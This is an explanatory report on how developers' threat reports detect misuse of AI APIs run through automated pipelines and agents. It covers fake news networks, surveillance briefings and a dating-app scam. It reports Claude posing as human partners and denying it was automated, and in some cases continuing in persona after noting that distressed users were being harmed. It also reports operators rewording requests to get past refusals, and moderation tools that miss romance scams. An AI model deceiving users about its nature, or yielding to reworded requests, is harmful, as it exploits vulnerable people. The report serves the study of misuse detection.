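# Misuse campaigns run through automated AI API pipelines: what developers' threat reports disclose

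## Automated API traffic and developer threat reports

Most people use OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini by typing into a chat window, but businesses often write programs that send requests to the underlying language models automatically, sometimes by the thousand or the million. Some customers have used such programs for propaganda, fraud, espionage and hacking, and since 2024 the developers have published threat reports about people they caught. These reports are the main public evidence on how a company can notice abuse of its model when no person starts or reads the individual requests.

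### Calls, keys, pipelines and agents

Suppose an online garden-tool shop has 4,000 product descriptions, most of them in the suppliers' wording, and the owner wants to replace them overnight with texts in one style. A programmer opens an account with a model developer and enters a payment card. The developer issues an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account and determines who is billed. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another without a web page in between. The programmer's script takes the first description from the shop's database and sends it to the model with the key and an instruction about tone and length. The new text comes back a few seconds later. An API call is one such request from a program and the reply to it.

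The developer's servers check the API key but don't verify who is using it. Any program that has the key can make calls, and the account owner is billed for them and comes under any suspicion they raise.

The script can loop through the list to make the 4,000 calls, or submit all the requests together as a batch, which the developer's servers work through as capacity allows. The programmer could also chain three calls for each product, one to rewrite the text, one to translate it into German, and one to check the result against the supplier's data sheet. The program would then make 12,000 calls in a night and publish whatever passes the check. A program like this, which makes model calls in sequence or in batches and passes the results on without a person handling each one, is called a pipeline.

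A pipeline follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, whereas an agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools and chooses each step based on the result of the last. The shop's agent might have a catalogue search, a page editor, and an instruction from the owner to find and correct outdated descriptions. The model first requests a search. The shop's program runs it and sends the results back in a new call, the model replies with an edit, and the loop continues until nothing is left to correct. Each turn of the loop is another API call, so one sentence from the owner can lead to hundreds of calls whose content no person wrote or foresaw.

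### Where the human is missing

During the shop's overnight run, nobody types the individual requests and nobody at the developer reads them. Either can happen without the other. When a person types a question into a chat window, almost always no one at the developer reads it. An investigator who opens the logs of a suspicious account that runs on a timer is reading requests that no one typed individually.

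Human reviewers cannot read each request and reply in traffic of this size. Developers instead use classifiers, models that score requests or replies for signs of prohibited use, and have investigators examine the accounts flagged by those scores or by other leads. Investigators use software too. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that its teams use its own models to pursue leads and analyse how adversaries interact with the platform. Investigators may have little to read under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer does not store the content of calls after processing.

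On the caller's side the absence comes in degrees, and four grades cover most cases.

| Grade | What the person does | In the shop | Requests for each human action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed requests | Writes and sends every request | The owner pastes descriptions into a chat window one at a time | 1 |
| Launched batch | Starts a run and collects the output | A programmer starts the script at closing time | 12,000 |
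| Decision points | Chooses or approves before the work goes on | The program stops after each of 20 product categories and waits for the owner | 600 |
| Standing schedule | Sets a timer once | Every night the program rewrites whatever the suppliers have added | No fixed number |

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is a decision-point case, with four to six human decisions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives an example of a standing schedule, in which a Chinese-speaking group kept thirteen agents collecting material from websites on a scheduled job. The same group's operators stepped in by hand during intrusions, so a single campaign can fall under more than one grade. The grades also don't measure harm, since one typed request may do more damage than a year of scheduled ones.

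### Ordinary automation

Traffic like the shop's would look strange in a chat window but is normal over the API. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of studies of how customers use Claude, reported in September 2025 that 77% of business uses over the API followed automation patterns, against about 50% on Claude.ai, its chat site. Automation here means that the customer hands a task to the model rather than learning from it or working through several drafts with it. In January, Anthropic (2026) found that automated use was still dominant in API traffic. These percentages describe how customers work with the model, not whether a person typed each request. API customers reach the model through a program whichever pattern they follow, so the share of calls that nobody typed is probably higher than 77%.

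Agents have since spread automated use beyond the API. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compared sessions that produced a blog post or an article. The median conversation in the company's chat and office-work products took 13 rounds, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, contained a single human prompt. Software engineering is still the largest use of agents, accounting for nearly half of the tool calls they make through Anthropic's public API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

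A rule that flagged any account sending thousands of near-identical requests at three in the morning would flag many legitimate businesses, such as a garden shop that runs automated requests overnight. A propaganda site that rewrites other people's news stories sends similar traffic. Each request contains a fixed instruction and a text, and the reply goes straight to a web page.

The wording of a request does not always show whether it is abusive. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. OpenAI's investigators therefore give more weight to patterns in an actor's behaviour than to isolated interactions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the same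 difficulty with a China-linked actor, whose questions to Gemini would have been benign from a genuine participant in a security competition.

### The threat reports

OpenAI started its series of threat reports on 14 February 2024, when it announced that it had closed the accounts of five state-affiliated groups, two with ties to China and one each with ties to Iran, North Korea and Russia. It had found them with the help of Microsoft's threat intelligence team. The groups had mostly used its models to look up public information, translate, find coding errors and run basic coding tasks. In May, OpenAI published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). Influence operations are efforts to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind them. By October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks.

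For two years, most of OpenAI's reports gathered unrelated cases. The June 2025 report had ten, four of them probably Chinese in origin, as the security writer Bruce Schneier noted on his blog (Schneier (2025), *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*). More recent reports are narrower. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a single campaign around a self-described expert community in Israel, and its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers two operations that hid behind invented journalists and a think tank.

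Google published its first report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, in January 2025 and an update that November. Updates have since come roughly every quarter. The latest is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. Google's analysts have a wider view than most. In May 2026 the group listed its sources as Gemini, its own research and the work of Mandiant, the Google business that companies call in after a break-in, so it can sometimes study an attack from the victim's side. It also covers misuse of other companies' models.

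Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team issued reports in March, August and November 2025. Anthropic published the next report on 10 September 2026, covering activity the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It has seven parts: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, scams and fraud, and illicit distillation, which means collecting a model's replies in bulk, without permission, to train another model.

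A case study usually describes what the developer knows about the people behind the accounts, then what they asked the model for, and finally assesses the effect. OpenAI's headings in 2025 were Actor, Behavior, Completions (the model's replies) and Impact. By August 2026, it had replaced Behavior and Completions with AI activity and Non-AI activity. This division is useful because the evidence for the two comes from different sources.

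*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two cases. In one, OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs (services that disguise a user's location) and asked for cartoons and short English comments against American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI had all of this in its own records, but its investigators had to search the social network X to learn where the comments went. They found probably fake accounts that had posted the material, and linked them to a larger network partly because accounts from both groups had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other. The investigators could not determine which institution the operators belonged to. They placed the operation in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations by how far they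 spread, because it had stayed on one platform and drawn little or no observable engagement.

In cyber cases, developers assess whether the model gave an attacker anything new. OpenAI found no evidence of this in the malware cases it described in October 2025. Anthropic uses the word "uplift" for how much more harm an actor did with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. It also gives each group it has observed misusing its models a Generative Threat Group (GTG) number, such as GTG-1002, so that readers can follow the group across reports.

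All three companies say they "disrupted" operations. OpenAI's examples of disruption in 2024 were disabling accounts, terminating services and limiting access to resources. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote of disabling accounts and projects, the units under which Google customers' programs run. The developers often also warn other companies or the authorities, and adjust their classifiers and models. Disruption does not require an arrest, and the people behind an operation can return with new accounts or switch to another model. In October 2025, OpenAI devoted a case study to the return of "Stop News", an influence operation of likely Russian origin.

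Developers also choose which cases to publish, and they choose striking ones. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. Cyber operations fill 37 pages of that report, influence operations 40, and scams and fraud four. These page counts don't show how common each kind of misuse is. Outsiders can seldom check the individual cases either, because usually only the developer can see the traffic.

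### What a developer can see

A developer handling an API call can see the text of the request and the reply, the timing and volume of the traffic, the account's payment and registration details, and the network address the call came from. It cannot see what the caller does with the reply. It can see a little more when the model is used as an agent, because each new request includes the result of the previous step.

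Small details in these records can be important. OpenAI noticed that many accounts in one Korean-language cluster were active in the same narrow time windows, and in another case it matched a ChatGPT account's email address to one that had reportedly sent phishing messages. But the records can also be misleading or incomplete. Anthropic pointed out that when an intruder uses a stolen API key, the activity appears under the name of the key's legitimate owner. An actor may also spread a job over several companies' models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes, so that each developer has records of only part of it.

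An actor who runs a model on private hardware leaves no record with any developer. Schneier called the reports a "brief window" for this reason, and predicted in June 2025 that threat actors would be running their models locally within a year. Cases continued to appear steadily through 2026, which counts against his timing. This is weaker evidence against the underlying worry that actors will move out of developers' view, since no developer can count those who have already left. OpenAI noted in June 2026 that the Chinese "cyber special operations" it had reported on earlier that year favour locally deployed Chinese open-weights models, which anyone can download and run.

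## Influence campaigns run by script

Anthropic described nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. In two of them, a program produced the text in bulk. Anthropic traced one to an advertising agency in France and the other to a single person in Bangladesh.

### Two article factories

The French network, GTG-54002, was linked to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency. It had about 70 invented news sites, each posing as an independent local newsroom. The operators registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025, ran all the sites from one shared installation, and generated the text through a single Claude account. They published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, an average of 127 per site.

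Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch. For others, the program gave Claude a real journalist's story and asked for a version with a political slant to suit one country's readers. Every request specified the same machine-readable layout, an exact length and a few links to other pages on the site. The fixed layout makes this a pipeline because the next program can find the headline and body in the reply and put them on a web page without anyone opening it. The articles carried the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the articles and shared them.

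The articles followed no single political line. The operators sometimes slanted one source story in opposite directions for two audiences. They also added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated regions without their original context. Anthropic concluded that the agency was selling influence to whoever paid, a business it calls "influence-as-a-service". The Democratic Republic of Congo stood out in the coverage, with 318 articles that typically took its government's side on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in that conflict, but it could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

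On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes, which would be hard if a person were handling each one. Anthropic does not state whether a person or a timer started each run, so the network at least ran in batches and may have run on a schedule. Either way, people presumably made the political choices beforehand, when they wrote the instructions for each site.

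The Bangladeshi operation, GTG-54006, was smaller, and its stories were entirely made up. The operator, in Gaibandha District, used a custom program that called Claude's API and each time requested 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 picture descriptions for an image generator. The text was in Bengali and promoted the Awami League, which lost power in the uprising of July 2024, against its rivals. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote in an internal note. Other software turned the text into audio and video, and a second program queued the videos on YouTube at least a month ahead. The operator wanted enough material for a continuous cycle of livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural party supporters with limited literacy.

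Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions across 29 accounts. Each total is exactly a hundred times one batch, so the program probably ran about a hundred times. One person typing into a chat window could send that many requests in a day or two. The program mostly saved work between the steps, since nobody had to copy stories into the voice software or be awake when a video went online. The text seems to have been generated in batches that someone launched, while publishing ran on a standing schedule. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for any of it.

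### Smaller scripts, or none

Only part of the Malaysian operation, GTG-84005, ran through a pipeline. Anthropic linked the operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to a platform for manipulating elections. The platform had about a thousand fake X accounts, a news site called Malaysia Pulse, and fake dossiers on an opposition politician and civil-society groups. It used census data and millions of voter records to target people in each of the country's 222 constituencies by race, religion and attitude to royalty.

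The news site worked like the French ones. A program collected real Malaysian reporting, Claude rewrote it several times, and the site published the results under made-up names. It also reprinted articles from Russian and Chinese state media as independent Malaysian journalism. An operator produced most of the rest in working sessions, using Claude Code to build dashboards and software for managing the fake accounts. The resulting system could manage a thousand accounts without a person at each one. When Claude refused a request, as it did after recognising one dossier as material for political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording and carried on.

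In the Kenyan case, GTG-54004, one person apparently typed requests to Claude by hand, without a program. In several sessions, this person supplied a topic, talking points and hashtags and asked for exactly 50 posts that would look like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. Many posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election. The same person used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands. Typing requests by hand is the lowest grade of automation, though each request yielded 50 posts. Large numbers of near-identical comments on a social network are therefore poor evidence that anyone used the API.

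Two other operations relied on stored instructions. Anthropic linked GTG-84006 to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, and its political front. The people involved shared an agent that kept long-term memory files on what to write, which sources to use and which words to avoid, and it could keep producing content without a user directing each session. People still decided what came out. A committee approved material, and correctors passed texts up to managers. Anthropic attributes GTG-84002 with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. In that operation, one operator loaded the same mission statement into hundreds of sessions, which saved much of the typing even though a person still opened each one. The operator also ran about 300 fake influencer accounts.

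### Briefings on dissidents

In GTG-14022, a China-based operator used Claude to process 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. Claude scored each article for political sensitivity, rewrote it in official terminology ("Taiwan authorities" in place of "Taiwan government") and formatted the result as a briefing for officials. The briefings listed dissidents, ethnic minorities, labour and student activists and foreign media as threats to stability. Some recommended enforcement measures that only a state could carry out. Anthropic believes, with medium confidence, that the operator was a contractor with government clients.

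The steps were almost the same as the French agency's. The contractor kept a version-controlled manual for the process and ran the process inside Claude's code-execution environment with what Anthropic called "minimal human intervention". This daily routine was close to a standing schedule, although a person may have started each day's run.

The other Chinese cases in the report vary in how much they were automated. A police academy student used Claude to produce a report that named ten private citizens for "control", a term that covers intercepting petitioners, coercive summonses and close monitoring. Claude had refused an earlier version of the request. A municipal cyber police unit automated the collection of posts, searches of a government surveillance database and a daily report to supervisors. A local state security bureau wrote up its daily routine as a manual for colleagues. Anthropic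 found that a religious affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its subjects included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist groups, Falun Gong and the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan.

Some of the customers are not Chinese. An account that Anthropic tied to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor, gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and got back each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating. Anthropic banned the account at the pilot stage. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design an interception platform for the state intelligence service, and a ban came too late to stop it. The finished platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and writes dossiers with a language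 model on the service's own machines. Anthropic could see the engineering work but cannot see the automated use.

### The cases of 2025

In the oldest of Anthropic's influence cases, the model had more discretion than in the French pipeline. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran over 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator gave each account a persona with its own political alignment. Claude decided, based on the client's aims, whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts, and it wrote the comments. Claude also wrote prompts for image generators and judged the resulting images.

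In the French network, Claude decided the wording and the program published whatever Claude wrote. In this service, Claude also chose whom to approach and when. Anthropic called systems of this kind semi-autonomous. The accounts dealt with tens of thousands of real users, and it is hard to see how a person could have approved each like and reply, so the service was probably much more automated than an operation in which a person types each request. Anthropic suspected that some of the clients were states but could not confirm it.

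Two months later, OpenAI reported a case from the Philippines with a similar business model but much less automation. People connected to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company, used ChatGPT to analyse social media posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes for replies. They then asked for large numbers of comments on each theme, usually no more than ten words long, praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr or attacking Vice-President Sara Duterte. Dozens of TikTok accounts with almost no followers posted the comments under videos on five channels run by the operation, and other accounts posted them under news reports on Facebook. OpenAI named the operation "High Five", after the five channels and the operators' frequent use of emojis. The operators tried several times to return after OpenAI banned them.

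OpenAI mentions only ChatGPT accounts in the "High Five" case, which suggests that people typed the requests. This is not conclusive, because people can automate a chat product too. The same June 2025 report describes a fake-employment scheme in which ChatGPT users produced résumés with looping scripts. But OpenAI describes no program for "High Five", and the three stages (analyse, pick a theme, request comments) look like work done by hand.

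### OpenAI's cases of 2026

The pattern continued in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), which describes four influence cases and identifies ChatGPT accounts in all of them. The only API customer in the report was part of a romance scam.

"Trolling Stone" was a campaign on behalf of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Users in several countries asked ChatGPT for news articles and for comments on those articles, and one set of instructions required every fake account to post 20 times a day. In "No Bell", a user who was probably in Russia wrote long articles on African politics and sometimes pasted in a manager's detailed edits. Many of the articles appeared under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. OpenAI found that byline on 53 articles but found no credible evidence that he exists. "Fish Food" supplied posts to Rybar, a Russian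 network with a large Telegram following, and to accounts with no declared link to it. In the fourth case, a person associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on "cyber special operations".

That last case shows that a developer may see little of an operation's automation. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. If the operators had a pipeline, they probably ran it on the Chinese models they favoured for local use and used ChatGPT only for the paperwork.

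In the two Chinese clusters that OpenAI reported in June 2026, people again typed their requests into ChatGPT, often for a set number of short comments. One cluster posed as ordinary Americans worried that data centres were raising their electricity bills. Its users still asked for the text by hand, but they were automating the posting. They asked for code to log in automatically and manage interactions across several social networks, and had ChatGPT reformat lists of usernames and links for spreadsheets. OpenAI's August case was simpler, with operators in Russia typing requests for posts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. The institute's website didn't come from ChatGPT, and 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked there were copies of work published elsewhere.

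The influence pipelines disclosed in detail come from Anthropic's reports, while the OpenAI cases mostly involve people typing prompts. The cases are few and were all selected for publication, so they are weak evidence that propagandists prefer Claude for automation.

### The Breakout Scale

Both companies rate influence operations on a scale Ben Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale*, published by the Brookings Institution in 2020. Investigators rarely know an operation's goals and can't measure changes in opinion, so Nimmo based the scale on how far the material spreads, which they can observe. A Category One operation stays in one community on one platform. A Category Two operation reaches either several platforms or several communities, and a Category Three operation reaches both. In Category Four, mainstream media pick up the material, and in Category Five, celebrities, candidates or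 other prominent people amplify it. An operation reaches Category Six if it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or if it includes a call for violence.

| Case | Grade of human involvement | Category | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts (GTG-54004) | Typed requests | One | Stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| Chinese comments on US technology policy | Typed requests | One | One platform, no sign of wider spread |
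| French agency (GTG-54002) | Launched batch or standing schedule | Two | Spread only through its own sites and accounts |
| Malaysian platform (GTG-84005) | Typed requests to build it, a pipeline for its news site | Two | Several platforms, no real communities |
| "High Five", Philippines | Typed requests | Two | Several platforms, little sharing by real people |
| Iranian exile network (GTG-84006) | Decision points | Two | Spread through its own media and accounts |
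| Bangladeshi fake news (GTG-54006) | Launched batch, scheduled publishing | Three | Matching videos on several channels and platforms |
| International Burke Institute | Typed requests | Three, lower end | Several platforms, some signs of real audiences |
| "Fish Food", Rybar | Typed requests | Three, top end | Wide spread across social media |
| "Trolling Stone", Argentina | Typed requests | Four, lower end | Some articles on Argentine news sites |
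| "No Bell", Africa | Typed requests | Four, lower end | Some articles on African news sites |
| Russian-run radio content, Central African Republic (GTG-04001) | Typed requests | Four | Daily broadcasts on a local station |

None of the scripted operations was rated above Category Three, and every operation in Category Four depended on people typing. The sample is too small and selective to show that automation hurts an operation, but it does not suggest that more automated operations spread further.

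The categories are based on the number of platforms and communities, not readers, so 8,913 French articles were rated lower than 300 Bangladeshi stories. The Bangladeshi videos appeared on several channels, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those accounts, and another analyst might reasonably have put the operation in Category Two. "Trolling Stone" was placed in Category Four because a few regional news sites ran its articles, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions.

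*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale works for campaigns that seek to go viral but misses those that don't need a wide audience. Anthropic had made the same point about its 2025 case, in which the personas built long-term contact with real users and promoted moderate positions. The Iranian exile network is a stronger example. Its operators had the agent copy a real activist's writing style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware they were talking to an impostor. They also built psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. The operation is Category Two on the scale, the same as spam under TikTok videos in the Philippines, though being exposed could be far more dangerous for the people involved.

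### Who saw the material

Most of the content reached few real readers. Anthropic wrote that most of what it discovered drew little or no authentic engagement, and its French case is typical. In "High Five", the operators posted thousands of comments, and none that OpenAI found had ten or more replies, likes or shares. They wrote several hundred for a single ABS-CBN Facebook post that had about 23,000 comments in total.

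In one internal status report on the Chinese "cyber special operations", the user recorded over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts received over 300 shares or comments, a success rate below 0.3% by the unit's own standard, even though the unit had a motive to make its results look good. The reports also claimed that harassment had driven some dissidents to post less or give up, which share counts would not capture.

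Google Threat Intelligence Group came to a similar view in May 2026. It had seen operators linked to Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia use AI for political satire and other material, and people ask for help with articles, images and code. It had not found the resulting content in circulation, and judged that none of these attempts had given influence campaigns a breakthrough capability. However, it did find suspected AI-cloned voices of real journalists in videos from Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign.

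Low engagement figures are not entirely reliable, because bans may lower them and fake engagement inflates them. Anthropic says it stopped the French network before the network could build an audience. In a Chinese case from June 2025, OpenAI saw a network generate 220 comments for a TikTok video that displayed 199, so most of the apparent discussion came from the network itself. Two of the network's TikTok videos had 25,000 likes in total, and OpenAI could not tell how many were real.

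"Fish Food" is the closest to an experiment on what produces reach. A user generated seven short posts with one request, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The posts differed in wording, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean, but a gap that large is much easier to explain by the size of the following than by the text. A pipeline can generate many posts more easily than it can supply an account that people already follow.

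State media already have an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that Russia's Wagner Group set up in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner. The material aired daily on FM radio, and Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried it. The operator also scored the station's staff on their articles and asked Claude whom to dismiss. In GTG-24015, four people used Claude as a sub-editor for Russian outlets, including a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova and an employee of a state broadcaster who prepared captions and voiceover scripts. The texts that Anthropic could match to published material ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy read on air. Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude.

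### What automation bought

Since so few people read the articles, the obvious reason to pay for the pipeline is that it saves labour. Anthropic judged that each of the Russian state-media workers was producing what would normally take a team of editors, and the Bangladeshi operator ran a small television schedule alone. But automating the writing doesn't always shrink an organisation. According to the Chinese user's reports, 300 operators in one province did influence work even though they had AI models to use.

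A better explanation for many of these cases is that the operators were selling volume. The French agency, the Istanbul software company and the Philippine marketing firm were all businesses, and the Kenyan operator also promoted shops. A client may have no way to check whether a campaign changed minds, but can count articles, comments and views, and so could pay for more work even if the campaign persuaded no one. The Philippine operators used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and statistical analyses of their own campaign. The Istanbul company's dashboards showed likes and views for each politician, and a setting controlled how many artificial views a target should get. Anthropic saw one request for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. OpenAI wrote that "Trolling Stone" seemed designed to create the appearance of engagement rather than to achieve it.

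Low reach is reassuring about fake news sites, but it isn't a useful measure for surveillance pipelines such as the Chinese contractor's. A surveillance briefing only has to reach the right official, and its consequences for the people named in it don't depend on how many others read it.

Some articles may also be meant for machines. The French operators designed theirs to raise their sites' search rankings, which helps later articles rank well whether or not anyone reads the early ones. Chatbots that search the web could also find them. A French state service has mapped 193 pro-Russian sites that publish in bulk but have almost no human readers, according to Le Courrier de France's *Ce réseau russe publie des milliers d'articles que presque personne ne lit* (2026). One German-language site published 1,687 articles on a single day in June 2023, or one every 51 seconds.

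There is some evidence that this can work. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered. In 128 answers from each model on contested matters, Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites 70% of the time and Mistral 71%. GDI deliberately looked for gaps in coverage, so the rate for everyday questions is probably much lower. Anthropic gives no example of an article from the French network appearing in a chatbot's answer, and its engagement figures would not show whether this had happened.

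## Scams run by automated chat and scripted messages

A scam only works if the target replies, whereas the French and Bangladeshi article programs could keep publishing even if no one read the articles. Once a target replies, someone has to keep the conversation going, sometimes for weeks. Claude did most of that work in one fraud that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026.

### A dating network with invented members

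Anthropic traced the operation, GTG-15001, to an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the United States. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles in a user's feed were personas run by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people.

The personas accounted for roughly 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. Anthropic gives only the totals, but they work out to an average of about two messages a second, or about 500 per persona and 94 per user. If the total includes the users' own messages, Claude's share is about half. Someone who sent a message every 30 seconds for twelve hours every day would send about 20,000 in the same period, so the studio would have needed nearly 120 people typing at that pace.

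Real people made up the other quarter of the feed. The studio recruited them by invitation and paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. Their main job was to make the app seem genuine by doing what Claude could not, such as appearing live on video. A second, small model from another developer partly automated their typing by suggesting three replies at a time, and the worker tapped one. That model also scored faces for attractiveness and screened photos and voice recordings, while a third model edited the profile pictures. The developers of the second and third models would have seen little of the business beyond short replies and portraits.

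Users had a limited quota for matching and messaging, which they refilled with coins bought in the app. The studio's software also generated fake likes and profile visits, played recorded video when no real person was free, and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot. Anthropic does not report how much the studio earned.

The app's users set off many of the calls by sending messages to someone they thought was a possible date. No employee typed these requests, launched them as a batch or scheduled them. The traffic therefore probably rose and fell with users' free time, as with any consumer chat app, rather than coming in sudden bursts like the French network's articles.

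### What a single exchange showed

An app built on a model usually sends a system prompt with each call, giving the model standing instructions about its role. Anthropic found that the studio's system prompt read like that of an ordinary role-play or companion app, where people knowingly chat with an invented character. Claude stayed in persona in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Neither the charging nor the deception was visible in any single exchange, because the false claim was in the app's advertising, the coins were in its payment system, and the personas were mixed with real people in its feed.

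The system prompt told Claude never to disclose that it was automated. This is a weak warning sign, since the makers of an honest role-play app may also want a character to stay in role. Models tend to comply with such instructions. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a human persona and a similar instruction. They asked each model 100 times, in five different wordings, whether it was an AI, and none ever said it was.

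The same researchers tested whether filters that check one message at a time can detect a romance scam. They generated 250 week-long dialogues covering the stages before anyone asks for a large payment, and ran every message through moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta. None of the tools correctly flagged any dialogue. OpenAI's tool flagged messages in 18.8% of them, but only harmless ones, such as friendly teasing that it classed as harassment. Meta's tool flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, which contain explicit threats.

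The failure of the OpenAI and Google tools is not very surprising, because a model wrote all these dialogues and the tools look mainly for abusive language. App makers use such tools to check their own products, and the test does not measure the detection that developers run on API traffic. But the result fits what Anthropic found, since a reviewer who read all 2.36 million messages would probably have seen mostly friendly conversation.

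In a small number of sampled cases, Claude identified harm to the user in its reasoning, the working text that a model produces before its reply, but still answered in persona. Some of these users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic doesn't give the number of cases or the size of the sample. This kind of harm can be visible in a conversation even when the charging isn't, because the user's distress is in the text. A refusal would not have exposed the business, but it might have prevented someone in trouble from receiving another reply from an invented partner.

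Patterns across many API calls were more useful for detection than the content of any single call. The personas all followed the same fixed sequence of conversational stages, and most of the accounts belonged to Chinese networks that resell access to models. Anthropic often removes such accounts through its general enforcement against account abuse, which does not have to depend on the content of the messages.

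### A bot for scammers

In an earlier service, people still conducted the conversations with victims. In August, Anthropic (2025) described this service, a Telegram bot that its makers marketed to romance scammers. It had over 10,000 monthly users and operated mainly in Chinese, with support for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. It offered models from several developers, including some for improving profile pictures, and advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning the one that wrote with the most emotional intelligence. Anthropic found the bot after a lead from an independent researcher.

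Scammers who used the bot asked for each message and could read it before sending it to the victim. But they were customers of the bot, not of Anthropic, and their requests reached Claude through the bot's program.

Anthropic calls the dating network a "cousin" of this bot and says it operated at a much larger scale. But the published figures aren't directly comparable, because the bot's 10,000 users were the people writing to victims. If each wrote to three different people, they reached 30,000, more than the 25,000 on the dating apps.

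### Ping, zing and sting

OpenAI's investigators divide a scam into three stages. The "ping" is the first contact, such as a text message or an advertisement. In the "zing", the scammer stirs up an emotion that makes the target easier to manipulate, such as attraction, excitement about a deal or fear of an unpaid bill. In the "sting", the scammer takes the target's money or valuable information. One message can cover the first two stages, as when a stranger's text offers implausibly high pay for very little work.

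In the scams OpenAI has reported, people carry out most of each stage themselves. The networks in *Scam operations* (2025) probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and mostly fitted ChatGPT into methods they already used. Most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation. One Cambodian group went further and had ChatGPT write detailed biographies for fake investment experts. Its members then pasted in messages from their targets and asked for replies in character.

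Another group, also probably in Cambodia, invited people to WhatsApp chats where half a dozen supposed investors were discussing their trades. The scammers wrote every part of the conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. One request could therefore supply a whole scripted discussion, much as one request supplied 50 posts in the Kenyan influence case. OpenAI could follow the scam from the victim's side because one of the scammers' text messages had gone to an OpenAI investigator.

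"Date Bait", from February 2026, is the closest of OpenAI's cases to an automated scam. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, very likely based in Cambodia, that were running a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. Advertisements on social media led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of relationship he wanted and sent him to Telegram. There, a mix of automated messages and people using ChatGPT continued the conversation.

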